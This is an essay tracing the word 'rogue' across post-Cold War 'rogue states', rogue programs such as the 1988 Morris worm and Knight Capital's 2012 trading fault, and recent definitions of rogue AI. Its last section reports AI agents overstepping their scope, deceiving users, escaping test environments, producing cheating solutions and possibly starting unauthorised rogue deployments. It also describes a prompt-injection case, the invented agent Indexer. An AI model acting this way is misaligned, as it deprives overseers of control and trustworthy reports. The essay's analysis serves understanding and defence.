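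The nuclear criterion had a similar problem. William Perry, Clinton's defence secretary, had said that the illicit demand for nuclear and chemical technology came "primarily" from a group of nations that some called the "Rogues Gallery". But in May 1998 India and then Pakistan, neither of which was on the list, tested nuclear weapons. Both had more advanced nuclear weapons programmes than any country on it.

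The gaps in the list show that bad behaviour wasn't enough to get a country called a rogue. Usually it also had to be a country whose help Washington could do without. This inconsistency doesn't show that the listed countries were innocent. Litwak, despite his criticism, held that the label rested on "tangible external behavior of concern" in every case except Cuba.

### How Libya stopped being a rogue

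Libya was on both Reagan's list and Lake's. In 1992 the United Nations imposed sanctions on it because its ruler, Muammar Qaddafi, refused to hand over two officials accused of bombing an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988. Libya handed over the two men for trial in 1999, and the UN suspended the sanctions.

When Albright dropped the word "rogue" the following year, Libya welcomed the change but gained very little. It remained on the list of state sponsors of terrorism, which, unlike the word "rogue", had legal consequences. Boucher told reporters, for example, that the United States had to vote against World Bank loans to North Korea because the country was on that list.

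Libya got off the list by meeting specific demands. In 2003 it accepted responsibility for the Lockerbie bombing, agreed to compensate the families, and announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. The United States lifted most of its trade sanctions in 2004 and removed Libya from the list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2006.

President Bush gave the invasion of Iraq in March 2003 much of the credit for Libya's later concessions, because he thought it had frightened Qaddafi. The Foreign Service Journal (2005) called the evidence for this largely circumstantial and asked why Iran and North Korea had not given in as well. Libya was already making concessions four years before the invasion, when it surrendered the Lockerbie suspects, though the war may have hurried the later ones.

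Qaddafi had ruled without free elections since 1969 and was still doing so in 2006. A country could therefore lose the label while its government went on repressing its people, even though Lake and the Bush White House had given repression as one of the reasons for applying it.

### A real danger or a useful enemy?

Some writers think the term names a real class of states. A contributor to the Hoover Digest argues that rogues have flouted the rules of great powers throughout history, and that modern ones do so through repression, terrorism and the pursuit of forbidden weapons. On this view, American officials noticed a danger that the Cold War had partly hidden.

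Others think the officials were looking for a danger. Michael Klare, a peace-studies scholar, argues this mostly from dates in MERIP's *The Rise and Fall of the Rogue Doctrine* (1998). On 15 November 1989, about a week after the Berlin Wall fell, General Colin Powell presented President George H. W. Bush with a plan to prepare for wars against regional powers instead of the Soviet Union. Powell expected Congress to cut the armed forces and wanted a plan that would limit the cuts. Bush approved it the following summer and announced it on 2 August 1990, a few hours after Iraqi troops began invading Kuwait. Many people took the speech for a response to the invasion, but Powell had proposed the policy months earlier.

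Homolar asks why the world's only superpower organised its defences around poor and militarily weak countries. She finds that three separate complaints, about repression, terrorism and weapons of mass destruction, came together under the name "rogue states" only after the Cold War. The invasion of Kuwait and the dispute over North Korea's nuclear programme in 1993 and 1994 helped officials to join them. In her account, somebody had to persuade the public that an invasion in the Persian Gulf was an example of a wider threat, and defence officials had both the opportunity and a reason to do so.

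She also gives examples of the domestic stakes. In April 1992 the Senate rejected a proposal to cut a further $4.2 billion, less than 2%, from the president's military budget. Senator Bob Dole said that enemies such as Saddam Hussein arose unexpectedly. Representative Sherwood Boehlert also warned of future enemies like Saddam, but admitted that deeper cuts would put people in his own district out of work. At the end of the decade American military spending was still almost as high as its Cold War average.

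Homolar accepts that rogue states may be a real threat, and her argument doesn't depend on denying it. People can benefit from the fear of a threat that exists. Klare's dates show that military planners wanted regional enemies before Iraq became one, and Iraq did then invade Kuwait.

The evidence that officials exaggerated the danger is stronger than the evidence that they invented it. According to Klare, the Pentagon was planning for enemies with 2,000 to 4,000 tanks and 500 to 1,000 combat aircraft, roughly what Iraq had in 1990. By 1998 Iraq had about a third of that strength. Of the other rogue states, only North Korea came close in numbers, and its equipment was much poorer.

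### Whose order were they defying?

Lake wrote that the outlaw states had chosen to remain outside "the family of nations". Elizabeth Saunders asks who belongs to this family and who decides. She distinguishes the *international system*, which includes every state, from an *international society*, a smaller group of states that share ideas about how to behave. There could be many such societies, such as one that admits only democracies or one that admits any state that renounces nuclear weapons. A powerful state can promote its own idea of who should belong, but it can't make the others agree.

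America's allies often disagreed. Eric Rouleau, a former French ambassador, wrote in 1995 that French political vocabulary had no equivalent for "rogue state". When Congress passed laws in 1996 to punish foreign companies for doing business with Cuba, Iran or Libya, the European Union objected so strongly that Clinton waived the penalties. American officials suspected that the Europeans mainly wanted to protect their trade. Saunders allows for such motives but insists that states can also sincerely disagree about what the rules are.

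The accused governments disagreed with the United States about who was breaking the rules. The day after Reagan's speech, Fidel Castro called him "the worst terrorist in the history of mankind" (*Reagan 'Worst Terrorist'--Castro*, Los Angeles Times, 1985). Castro's label had no practical effect because Cuba could not impose sanctions that would hurt the United States.

Still, some of the rules were more than American preferences. North Korea had signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, promising not to build nuclear weapons, while India and Pakistan had never signed it. If the offence is breaking a promise, there was a good reason to treat North Korea differently from India, whatever else influenced the list. By the same standard, Washington's complaint against Cuba was much weaker.

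The French philosopher Jacques Derrida went further than Saunders in *Rogues*, published in French in 2003. He took a sovereign to be whoever can decide when the ordinary rules don't apply, so every sovereign state has some power to put itself above the law, and the strongest states have the most. He concluded that the states best able to make war on rogues are rogues themselves. The American position on Iraq fits his description. The Globalist's *U.S. National Security New Challenges* quotes Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, as saying in September 2002 that if the UN Security Council could not agree on strong action, the United States would "have to take care of the problem" with anyone who wished to join it.

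But being able to break a rule is different from breaking it. Switzerland is as sovereign as Saddam Hussein's Iraq was, but it hasn't annexed a neighbour. If every state is a rogue, the word no longer distinguishes the states that have done something wrong. Derrida's argument is more useful as a demand for consistency, since a government that accuses others of ignoring international law invites people to check its own record.

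### Why threats were supposed to fail

*Deterrence* means preventing an attack by threatening a response so terrible that the attack isn't worth making. The United States and the Soviet Union deterred each other this way for decades. In the 2002 strategy, the White House argued that the threat of retaliation was "less likely to work" against the leaders of rogue states, because they took more risks and were willing to gamble with their people's lives. It said that traditional deterrence "will not work" only about terrorists, though some people mistakenly summarise the strategy as saying that rogue states cannot be deterred either.

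Even the weaker claim made isolation look like the sensible policy, because there is little point in bargaining with a government that is reckless and hostile by nature. Litwak complained that once officials had branded a country a rogue, they found it politically very difficult to try anything except containment and isolation, even when circumstances had changed.

The case for missile defence depended on doubt that the threat of retaliation would deter rogue states, since a country that can rely on that threat has less need to shoot missiles down. In 2000 Boucher justified the proposed system by citing nations that did not appear to be bound by the "traditional strategic stability" between the United States and Russia. A few days earlier, Clinton's defence secretary, William Cohen, had said on Russian television that the system would be directed against North Korea, Iran and Iraq. Bowen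 (2000), in *Rogue States*, welcomed the end of the term "rogue state" as overdue.

The last step was war. A *pre-emptive* attack is made against an enemy who is about to strike, and a *preventive* attack against one who might become dangerous later. Lawyers have often accepted pre-emptive attacks when the danger was imminent, for instance when armies were visibly mobilising. The White House proposed to "adapt the concept of imminent threat" and act even when the time and place of the enemy's attack were uncertain. It called this pre-emption, but the policy covers much of what others call prevention. Six months later the United States invaded Iraq, and inspectors afterwards found no stockpiles of the weapons that had been the main justification.

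There were good reasons to doubt the premise. Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and against its own Kurdish population. It still had them during the 1991 war but did not use them against the American-led forces, which could have retaliated with far worse. Rice herself had written in early 2000 that rogue states were "living on borrowed time" and recommended a clear threat of retaliation as the first line of defence.

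Hoyt suggests that American officials had misread the rogues' motives. He argues that such governments resist a much stronger country because they believe it wants to control or destroy them. Each new sanction confirms this belief, so they look for better weapons, which the stronger country then takes as proof of aggression. If he is right, threats may encourage a government to acquire nuclear weapons but still deter it from using them, because a government that wants the weapons in order to survive has strong reason to avoid a war that would destroy it. The White House treated the decisions to acquire and to use nuclear weapons as signs of the same recklessness.

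North Korea also showed that a supposed rogue would sometimes bargain. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its nuclear programme in return for fuel and two reactors poorly suited to making weapons. The agreement broke down in 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. Supporters of the rogue label could reasonably point to the collapse, but cheating on an agreement doesn't show that a government would start a nuclear war.

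### A rogue without an employer

A rogue state, unlike a rogue trader, stands outside the body that accuses it. In this *state picture*, an independent power rejects rules that others say it must follow. The rules may come from a treaty it has signed, from the UN Security Council or simply from Washington, and people who use the label seldom specify which. The state acts for its own purposes, which the White House believed were conquest and Hoyt thinks are survival.

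American officials applied the label mostly after 1990. When they applied it depended on defence budgets, domestic lobbies and the state of negotiations, as well as on what the countries had done. The remedies were to contain the state, defend against its missiles, change its government or attack it first. Nobody proposed supervising it better, which was the obvious remedy at Barings.

Rogue states differ from rogue traders mainly in having no principal. Barings could have withdrawn the authority it had given Leeson, but North Korea's government did not get its power from the United States or the United Nations. A treaty doesn't change this, because a state that signs one makes a promise to other states and does not become their employee. If it breaks the promise, they can complain, stop trading with it or, in extreme cases, fight it, but they can't withdraw its authority to govern, because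 they didn't grant it. Qaddafi gained trade and diplomatic relations when the State Department took Libya off its list in 2006, but his authority to govern Libya had never depended on the list.

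## Rogue programs: the 1988 Internet worm and Knight Capital in 2012

Computer users call a program rogue in two quite different situations. In one, the program has developed a fault. A faulty *process* (a running program) may repeat the same step endlessly or keep taking memory until nothing else on the machine can work. Administrators call this a runaway or rogue process and end it with a command called "kill" on many systems. The process might be a payroll program that has worked properly for years, and nobody gains from its failure.

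In the other situation the program does roughly what its author wanted, but the author had no right to run it on that machine. Lance Hoffman used the word this way in the title of *Rogue programs* (1990), a collection on viruses, worms and Trojan horses. A *virus* inserts copies of itself into other programs. A *worm* is a separate program that copies itself from one computer to the next, and a *Trojan horse* looks useful but does something its user doesn't know about. *Stopping Computer Crimes* (1989) describes viruses and worms as "forms of automated intrusion".

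In *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life*, the computer scientist Eugene Spafford (1994) writes that when a program does damage, programmers call the cause a bug if it was accidental and malicious code if someone intended it. A line that deletes the wrong folder could be either, and reading the line may not show which. Spafford also complained that people were quick to blame viruses for almost any problem, although most problems had other causes, especially operator mistakes.

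A program that spreads across a network is not necessarily malicious. Researchers at Xerox built worms that delivered mail and shut off idle workstations on an experimental network, and described the work in 1982. One worm accidentally disrupted service, but the researchers had the right to run it. The worm that Robert Tappan Morris released in 1988 is harder to classify.

### What did Morris want?

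On 2 November 1988 Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released his worm onto the Internet, which then connected about 60,000 computers and served mainly researchers. He started it from a machine at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) so that nobody would trace it to Cornell. By the next morning it had reached most major US research centres, and many machines had slowed severely or crashed.

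Morris's purpose is less certain than most retellings suggest. The Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991), states as fact that he meant to demonstrate how poor network security was. Spafford, writing before the trial in *The Internet Worm Incident* (1991), called the motive a mystery and was puzzled that so many people claimed to know it. He drew only two conclusions from the code. It contained nothing to destroy data, although Morris clearly had the skill to write code that did. It also contained nothing to stop the worm from spreading, so Morris probably did intend it to travel widely.

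Spafford allowed that Morris might have wanted to clog the network. The worm's design makes this unlikely, because Morris took care to keep it small and inconspicuous, and administrators would notice an overloaded machine. But this secrecy also makes it harder to believe that he intended a public demonstration. People would learn nothing about security from an unnoticed worm unless Morris later announced what he had done, which he may have planned to do.

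### One copy in seven

Most of the harm came from a miscalculation. Several copies on one computer would slow it down and make discovery more likely, so Morris had the worm check whether a computer already held a copy and leave it alone if the answer was yes. But an administrator could keep the worm out by setting up a computer to give a false "yes". To get around this, Morris programmed the worm to install another copy anyway on every seventh "yes". He badly underestimated how often the worm would query the same computer.

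One machine at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 infection attempts from Cornell in one night. If every attempt had ended in a "yes", a rule of one in seven would have put about 32 extra copies on that machine. Morris had also relied on people shutting down their computers every week or two, which would remove any accumulated copies, but at this rate machines failed within hours. At the University of Utah, the number of processes waiting to run on the main network machine reached about 100, when fewer than 10 was normal.

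Spafford, who worked from a reconstruction of the code, describes the rule differently. When two copies on the same machine detected each other, he writes, one of them quit after working for a while longer, but one copy in seven never checked for others and kept running. In both accounts, a one-in-seven exception led to the overload, and Spafford too suspects that Morris added it to defeat false answers.

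Morris soon realised that the worm was multiplying much faster than he had planned, and contacted a friend at Harvard. At 3:34 a.m. the friend posted an anonymous warning with instructions for stopping it. The network was so congested that the message took more than 24 hours to get through.

At 7:30 that morning, Spafford found that his machine at Purdue University was too overloaded for him to read his mail. He thought an earlier hardware problem had returned and asked for a restart. A restart would usually have stopped a runaway process. It also removed the worm, but only until another computer sent a new copy. That afternoon, staff at Purdue discovered that the worm had got back into machines they had already patched.

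Morris's worm therefore fits both meanings of "rogue program". He deliberately used it to break into other people's computers, then lost control of it. This combination is fairly common, since Spafford points out that many viruses are faulty and do damage their authors never planned.

### Where the figure of 6,000 came from

Popular accounts often say that the worm infected 6,000 computers. *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management*, a 1989 report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, traces that figure to a guess. Someone at MIT reportedly estimated that the worm had infected 10% of the machines there, and someone else applied that rate to all 60,000 computers on the Internet.

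But the worm could run on only two families of computer, and there was no reason to think that every site had as many of them as MIT. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network thought that between 1,000 and 3,000 machines had been infected. Spafford estimated that under 5% of the network's machines were infected, which also means fewer than about 3,000. The GAO still wrote "up to 6,000" in its summary and didn't mention its doubts until a later chapter.

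The cost is even less certain. The Harvard researcher estimated it at $100,000 to $10 million. The lower figure must be wrong if two government laboratories calculated their losses correctly, because one reported $72,500 and the other $100,000. *Viruses*, a trade-magazine article (Zalud, 1989), put the cost at $96 million, but its published abstract gives the wrong year for the worm. Most of the loss was staff time. The GAO found that the worm had not destroyed files, read private mail or revealed passwords.

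### Was he an insider?

In June 1989 the GAO warned that no federal statute dealt specifically with viruses, and that nobody had yet tested the closest one, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, in such a case. A jury convicted Morris under that act in 1990. He received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Virus Bulletin reported in June 1990 that many people thought the sentence lenient.

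In *Is Your System Safe?*, the journalist Frank Hayes (1990) wrote that Morris's crime was "creating a rogue computer program". The law, which did not mention rogue programs, punished anyone who intentionally entered certain computers without authorisation and thereby damaged information or kept legitimate users out, causing at least $1,000 in losses.

Morris argued on appeal that the government should have had to prove that he meant to cause damage as well as to gain unauthorised access. The Second Circuit disagreed, holding that he had to intend the access but not the damage. The mistake in his reinfection rule was therefore no defence, even though it explains why the worm did so much damage.

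Morris also argued that he was not really an outsider, because he had permission to use Internet computers at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley. He claimed that he had at most exceeded his authority, which is much like what Nick Leeson did at Barings. Congress had aimed this offence at people with no authority at all. The judges replied that permission to use one computer doesn't extend to others, and gave the example of a Labor Department employee who uses the department's computers to get into the FBI's. Morris had designed the worm to enter computers where he had no account, partly by guessing passwords. The trial judge had conceded that Morris might only have exceeded his authority by putting the worm on the first computer, but everything the worm did afterwards was trespass.

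Some people blamed the victims instead, for not fixing known weaknesses. The GAO found careless password practices and software companies that were slow to supply fixes. Spafford thought blaming the victims was like blaming an arson victim for not building her house out of fireproof metal. Société Générale lost nearly all of its claim against Jérôme Kerviel because of its own carelessness, but the bank had hired Kerviel and could have supervised him, while most of the worm's victims had presumably never heard of Morris.

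### Knight Capital's old code

On 1 August 2012, software at Knight Capital, an American brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, made billions of dollars' worth of share trades that no one wanted. The software was Knight's own, running on its own computers, and nobody had broken in. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American securities markets. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

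One of Knight's programs, SMARS, divided customers' orders into smaller ones. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, it might send the market ten orders for 100 shares each. An old function in the program, called Power Peg, used a counter to stop sending orders once the customer had all 1,000 shares. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its computers. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to another part of the program and never tested whether Power Peg still worked. Without the counter, Power Peg would keep sending orders after the customer's order had been filled.

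In July 2012 Knight updated SMARS for a new trading scheme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a marker that had once switched on Power Peg. Reusing it was safe only if Power Peg was gone. A technician copied the new code to seven of the program's eight servers but missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written rule requiring a second technician to do so.

When the market opened on 1 August, the seven updated servers processed the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the marker activated Power Peg. In about 45 minutes, while trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Its trades made up more than half the volume in 37 stocks whose prices moved by over 10%. Knight eventually lost more than $460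 million on these positions.

Staff tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, presumably because they suspected the update. Those servers still had the old code, so incoming orders began to activate Power Peg there too.

### The controls that failed

Knight had a chance to prevent this before the market opened. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

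The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty against Knight in its first case under a 2010 rule requiring brokers to control the risks of direct market access. The penalty was for lacking safeguards, not simply for having a bug. Knight did not compare the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, a check that would have revealed the problem almost at once. It had no firm-wide limit to stop trading automatically. It had given its technicians no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, although disconnection is the usual remedy for a runaway process.

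The SEC also criticised how Knight had handled an earlier accident. In October 2011 one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend test after real trading had resumed, and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system responsible but did not consider whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

The SEC found that Knight had "willfully" broken the rule. In American securities law, the word means only that a firm knew what it was doing, whether or not it knew it was violating a rule.

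### Knight and Barings

Knight's losses look much like those of a rogue trader. Like Barings, Knight had an account for trades that did not fit anywhere else, which it called the 33 Account and limited to $2 million. The unwanted shares went into this account, and the positions grew to more than three thousand times the limit. Senior staff saw the positions growing but could not tell where they came from, because the account mixed positions from several sources. The monitoring screen didn't show the limits, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

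At Barings, though, Leeson had chosen to exceed his limits and had false entries made to hide it. Nobody at Knight made such a choice. The technician did not realize he had failed to copy the new code to the eighth server, and the e-mails that Knight's system sent about the problem were accurate. The firm might have sacked him for carelessness, but there was no trader to prosecute and no fraud to uncover. Smaller bonuses might have restrained a trader who stood to gain from risk, but they would not have prevented the technician's mistake.

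The two cases also call for different kinds of checks. An automatic limit on the 33 Account would probably have stopped Knight's losses early, because the trades were recorded honestly, if sometimes late. Leeson's false entries could have defeated a limit that relied on his own books, so Barings needed someone independent to confirm the trades with the exchange. Knight's safeguards also had to work faster, because its software was losing roughly $10 million a minute, while Leeson built up his losses over two and a half years.

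### Two pictures of a rogue program

In the *runaway-process picture*, a program behaves harmfully through a fault, with no purpose behind the harm. In the *malicious-program picture*, a program carries out the purpose of someone who has no right to run it there. The usual answers to the five questions differ almost completely:

| Question | Runaway process | Malicious program |
|---|---|---|
| Whose rule was broken? | Perhaps nobody's; the program did something its owner did not want | The computer owner's rule about who may run software there, and usually the criminal law |
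| Was the offender inside or outside the body that made the rule? | The program was inside, because the owner installed it; there may be no offender | Usually outside, though an employee can plant a program too |
| Whose purpose did the act serve? | Nobody's | That of the person who wrote or sent the program |
| Who applied the label, and when? | The operator, when the machine slows down or the losses appear | The victim, a security expert or a journalist, after someone finds the program |
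| What remedy follows? | Stop the process, correct the fault, and add tests and automatic limits | Remove the program, close the way it got in, and find the person responsible |

Knight's case closely fits the first set of answers, except that the firm broke the SEC's rule requiring proper controls. Power Peg itself broke no rule and followed its instructions exactly, but those instructions no longer included a way to stop.

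A malicious program may also work exactly as written. It is "rogue" because it serves the wrong person, and that person has broken the rule. Writers who call the program itself rogue can forget this. Spafford suspected that describing such software as if it were alive had already confused people about what it was.

Two later uses of "rogue" in computer security concern permission in different ways. *Rogue security software* claims to have found viruses on a computer and charges the owner to remove them. The owner often installs it herself, so in a sense she has authorised it, but she did so believing it would protect her computer, when its purpose is to take her money. A *rogue access point* is a wireless device that someone has connected to an organisation's network without the administrators' permission. It counts as rogue even if it works perfectly. An employee may have plugged it in to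 get a better signal at her desk, or an intruder may have hidden it there to read the organisation's traffic. The administrator should disconnect it in either case, but needs to know who installed it to decide whether to explain the rules to a colleague or call the police.

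## How AI researchers and security bodies define "rogue"

A network administrator calls a wireless access point rogue because nobody gave permission for it. Researchers often define rogue AI differently. Two definitions from 2023 depend on how much harm a system could do or whose interests its goals oppose, and neither mentions permission. AI agents could do very little at the time, so the researchers were mostly describing a future danger.

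### Bengio's "potentially rogue AI"

The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio helped develop the neural networks behind today's AI. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, he defines a "potentially rogue AI" as an autonomous AI system that could behave in ways "catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans". He wrote that systems this dangerous did not yet exist.

Because the definition uses the word "could", a system can meet it through what it might do, even if it has never harmed or disobeyed anyone. An AI in charge of a country's nuclear missiles might be potentially rogue from the day the army switched it on, whether or not it ever launched one by mistake.

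Bengio's definition covers harm whether or not anyone intends it. In his simplest scenario, a person who wants to kill much of humanity builds an AI and gives it that goal. That AI is rogue in Bengio's sense even though it does what its owner asked, whereas nobody would call Nick Leeson a rogue trader if Barings had ordered him to bet on the Nikkei.

His other scenarios start with better intentions. People give a system a goal, and to reach it the system works out smaller goals that they may not foresee. For example, people might ask an AI to fix climate change without making clear enough what counts as harm. It might then design a virus that kills a large part of the population, because humans are the main obstacle.

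Bengio compares this with how companies behave. Society wants them to provide useful goods and services without doing harm, but that is hard to write as an instruction, so it tells them to make as much profit as they can within the law. Companies then find loopholes or lobby for laws that suit them, and the more powerful ones find more loopholes. He expects a similar problem with AI, where a small difference between what people wanted and what they asked for could do far more damage if the system is much more capable than they are.

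Bengio accepts that a system capable of causing a catastrophe may never do so, but argues that people should be cautious about building such systems because nobody has yet worked out how to align them well enough. That is a sensible argument about policy, and it also shows that "potentially rogue" is an estimate of risk. A journalist who drops "potentially" turns that estimate into an accusation against a system that may have done nothing.

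Since he applies the label before any harm happens, his remedies are preventive. He suggests banning powerful AI systems that act autonomously and negotiating treaties like those on nuclear weapons. He also recommends reducing poverty and injustice and treating mental illness, partly so that fewer people would want to build a murderous AI.

### Goals against "our interests"

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) defines rogue AIs as "systems that pursue goals against our interests". It divides the risks into four groups by cause. People or organisations are the main cause in three of them: malicious use, competition that pushes companies and armies into deploying unsafe systems, and accidents. The fourth group is rogue AIs, where the cause lies inside the AI system.

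A system must have goals to meet this definition, at least in the sense that it acts consistently to bring something about, but it needn't want to hurt anyone. It can go wrong through *proxy gaming*, for example, a form of reward hacking in which the system achieves what its designers can measure instead of what they want. People do this too. When French officials in Hanoi offered a reward for every rat's tail in 1902, residents cut off the tails and let the rats go.

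The paper is about catastrophes, but the definition sets no minimum level of harm. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of social media systems that try to maximise the time people spend on a site, often by showing them enraging content. Taken literally, the definition already makes these systems rogue. The researchers probably didn't mean that, since they use the example to illustrate a mechanism that might become catastrophic in a more powerful system.

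Hendrycks and colleagues also use "rogue" for systems whose goals come from a malicious person. Their chapter on malicious use warns that such people could "intentionally create rogue AIs", and describes ChaosGPT, an agent that somebody built on GPT-4 and told to "destroy humanity". It collected research on nuclear weapons and posted some tweets. ChaosGPT's goal was certainly against our interests, but it came from the builder, not from inside the system. Against malicious builders, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend restricting access to dangerous models and making developers legally liable for damage. When the cause is inside the system, they treat rogue AI mainly as a technical problem for researchers who study how to control AI.

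The word "our" is also a problem, because people's interests conflict. A military AI may serve one country and threaten another. Elizabeth Saunders asked who belonged to the "family of nations" that rogue states had supposedly left, and we can similarly ask whose interests count as "our interests".

The more dramatic scenarios that Hendrycks and colleagues describe closely resemble the image of a rogue state. AIs that had escaped control could ally with governments, offer them advanced weapons, and threaten to release bioweapons if anyone moved against the AIs. Hendrycks and colleagues even compare the way such AIs could steal money to North Korea's thefts. But they also describe a much quieter loss of control, in which people gradually hand over more decisions to AI systems, approving each step that puts the systems in charge, and the systems only start to misbehave years later.

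### OWASP's rogue agents

On 9 December, OWASP (2025), a non-profit best known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published a list of the ten most serious security risks of AI agents. The tenth, ASI10, is "Rogue Agents". Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario announced the list in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, where they wrote that some agents had begun showing "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". Their example was the "Replit meltdown" of 2025, in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's database.

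This wording describes an agent that leaves its task without an outsider prompting it. Other entries on the list deal with outsiders, such as attackers who hide instructions in a document (ASI01) or plant false information in an agent's memory (ASI06). Yet companies that explain ASI10 to their customers also include agents that an attacker has taken over. Microsoft describes the category as agents "drifting or being compromised". Snyk's lesson *Rogue agents* opens with "malicious or compromised AI agents". TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes the category as compromised or misaligned agents that "act maliciously while appearing legitimate". "Maliciously" makes sense for a hijacked agent, because somebody means harm, but using it for a misaligned agent assumes a motive that nobody has shown.

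A hijacked agent resembles a malicious program because it serves someone who has no right to use it, while an agent that deviates unprompted is closer to a rogue trader. Snyk explains that both belong in one category because ASI10 covers what happens after an agent stops behaving as intended, and other entries cover the original break-in. According to PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10*, the change in behavior can outlast the attack and continue after someone has removed its cause.

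Snyk's main example is an invented agent called Indexer, which keeps a company's internal search engine up to date by reading documents from approved collections. It reads a planted document, written like an ordinary memo from another team, that recommends broader coverage and calls engagement the best sign of value. Indexer treats this as guidance about its own job. It starts to read files outside the approved collections, which its permissions allow, and ranks security warnings lower because employees seldom open them. A compliance review later misses a known weakness because the warning no longer appears in searches.

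Indexer could open files it was not supposed to read, just as Leeson could sell options that Barings had never authorized him to sell. Both had technical access beyond their delegated authority, so checking access alone would have found nothing wrong. Snyk therefore wants companies to write a machine-readable description of what each agent is supposed to do, so that other software can block actions outside it. Snyk admits that most teams have never written one.

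If a well-meaning colleague had written the memo instead, Indexer would have done the same things. But the company would have no attacker to find, and would need only to correct Indexer and give it clearer instructions.

Snyk's lesson also describes rogue agents as "insider threats", which suggests a disloyal employee, and gives Knight Capital's losses in 2012 as a real-life parallel. But Knight's old code was just faulty. It had no attacker behind it and didn't reinterpret its task. The lesson therefore uses "rogue" for a hijacked program, an untrustworthy insider and an ordinary software fault.

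Such a broad category is practical because when an agent starts doing damage, the security team has to cut off its access immediately, whatever the cause. Snyk advises the team to save the agent's memory and recent actions at the same time, because otherwise they may be unable to tell whether it drifted or somebody compromised it. They need to know which happened before they let the agent work again, so the broad label is most useful in the first few minutes.

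### METR's rogue deployments

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, uses "rogue" more narrowly. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* defines a *rogue deployment* as "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". METR was studying the agents that AI companies use for their own work. A rogue deployment might begin if some of these agents started copies of themselves on the company's computers for a project that no employee knew about.

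This definition depends on permission, not the amount of harm, so agents that secretly spent their time on chess problems would count. The phrase "knowledge or permission" leaves it unclear whether agents still count if they keep running after staff discover them and try to shut them down. Humans would then know about the agents but wouldn't have given permission. METR evidently counts this as a rogue deployment too, since it considered whether a rogue deployment could survive a company's efforts to stop it.

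Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's written reasoning. Each also shared unpublished information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR organised the evidence under three headings familiar from criminal investigations.

*Means* refers to the harmful actions that agents could take. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which summarises its work from March to June, says that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were significantly weaker at tasks that needed strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of opponents.

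*Motive* refers to whether agents might attempt such actions. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. But METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power, except in artificial scenarios. The motive it found is therefore much closer to that of Leeson and Jérôme Kerviel, who wanted to look successful, than to the ambitions of a hostile government. The comparison is limited because "motive" here covers whatever makes an agent likely to try something, so METR didn't have to show that an agent wants anything the way a trader wants a bonus.

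*Opportunity* means whether an attempt could succeed, given the company's safeguards. Monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but METR did not conclude that these systems would stop every small attempt.

METR judged that the companies' agents "plausibly" had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but did not have the means to make them highly robust. A robust deployment could stay hidden during an active investigation or withstand a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected agents' ability to make deployments robust to improve substantially within months. Its conclusion was not a report that any agent had started a rogue deployment.

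The companies had some influence over what the public learned. They could not veto the report, but they could remove unpublished details about themselves, and any of them could have left the project without explanation before approving the release of its information. METR admits that, because it depends on good relations with the companies, it left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It says it still stands by its conclusions.

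### What METR's list of incidents contains

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which contains part of its evidence, listed 44 cases in June 2026 where agents took steps clearly against a user's intention. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* still gave the total as 44 after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, a break-in METR later investigated. METR adds cases as it finds them, so the number may have grown since.

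Each incident receives two scores. *Overreach* measures how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, for example by breaking out of an isolated test environment. *Deception* covers what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions, such as lying to the user. Both scales have four levels, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent.

| | Incidents |
|---|---|
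| All incidents on the list | 44 |
| Involved both overreach and deception | 25 |
| Involved steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review | 5 |
| Involved effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from logs | 0 |

The last figure is reassuring because it means routine monitoring could have caught every incident on the list if someone had applied it. But METR can list only incidents that it or the companies noticed and disclosed, and it warns that much more serious ones may exist.

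The total is weak evidence of how often agents misbehave, or of which company's agents are worst. Eighteen incidents came from METR's own tests, where it had found more than 100 cheating solutions and picked out the most interesting cases. Another 21 came from documents that Anthropic published about its models, and only three from OpenAI. That imbalance could mean that Anthropic's agents are worse, or that Anthropic described more incidents in enough detail for METR to use. The scoring also has a weakness, because METR used Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, to place each incident within its level, and seven of the incidents came from Anthropic's report on that same model.

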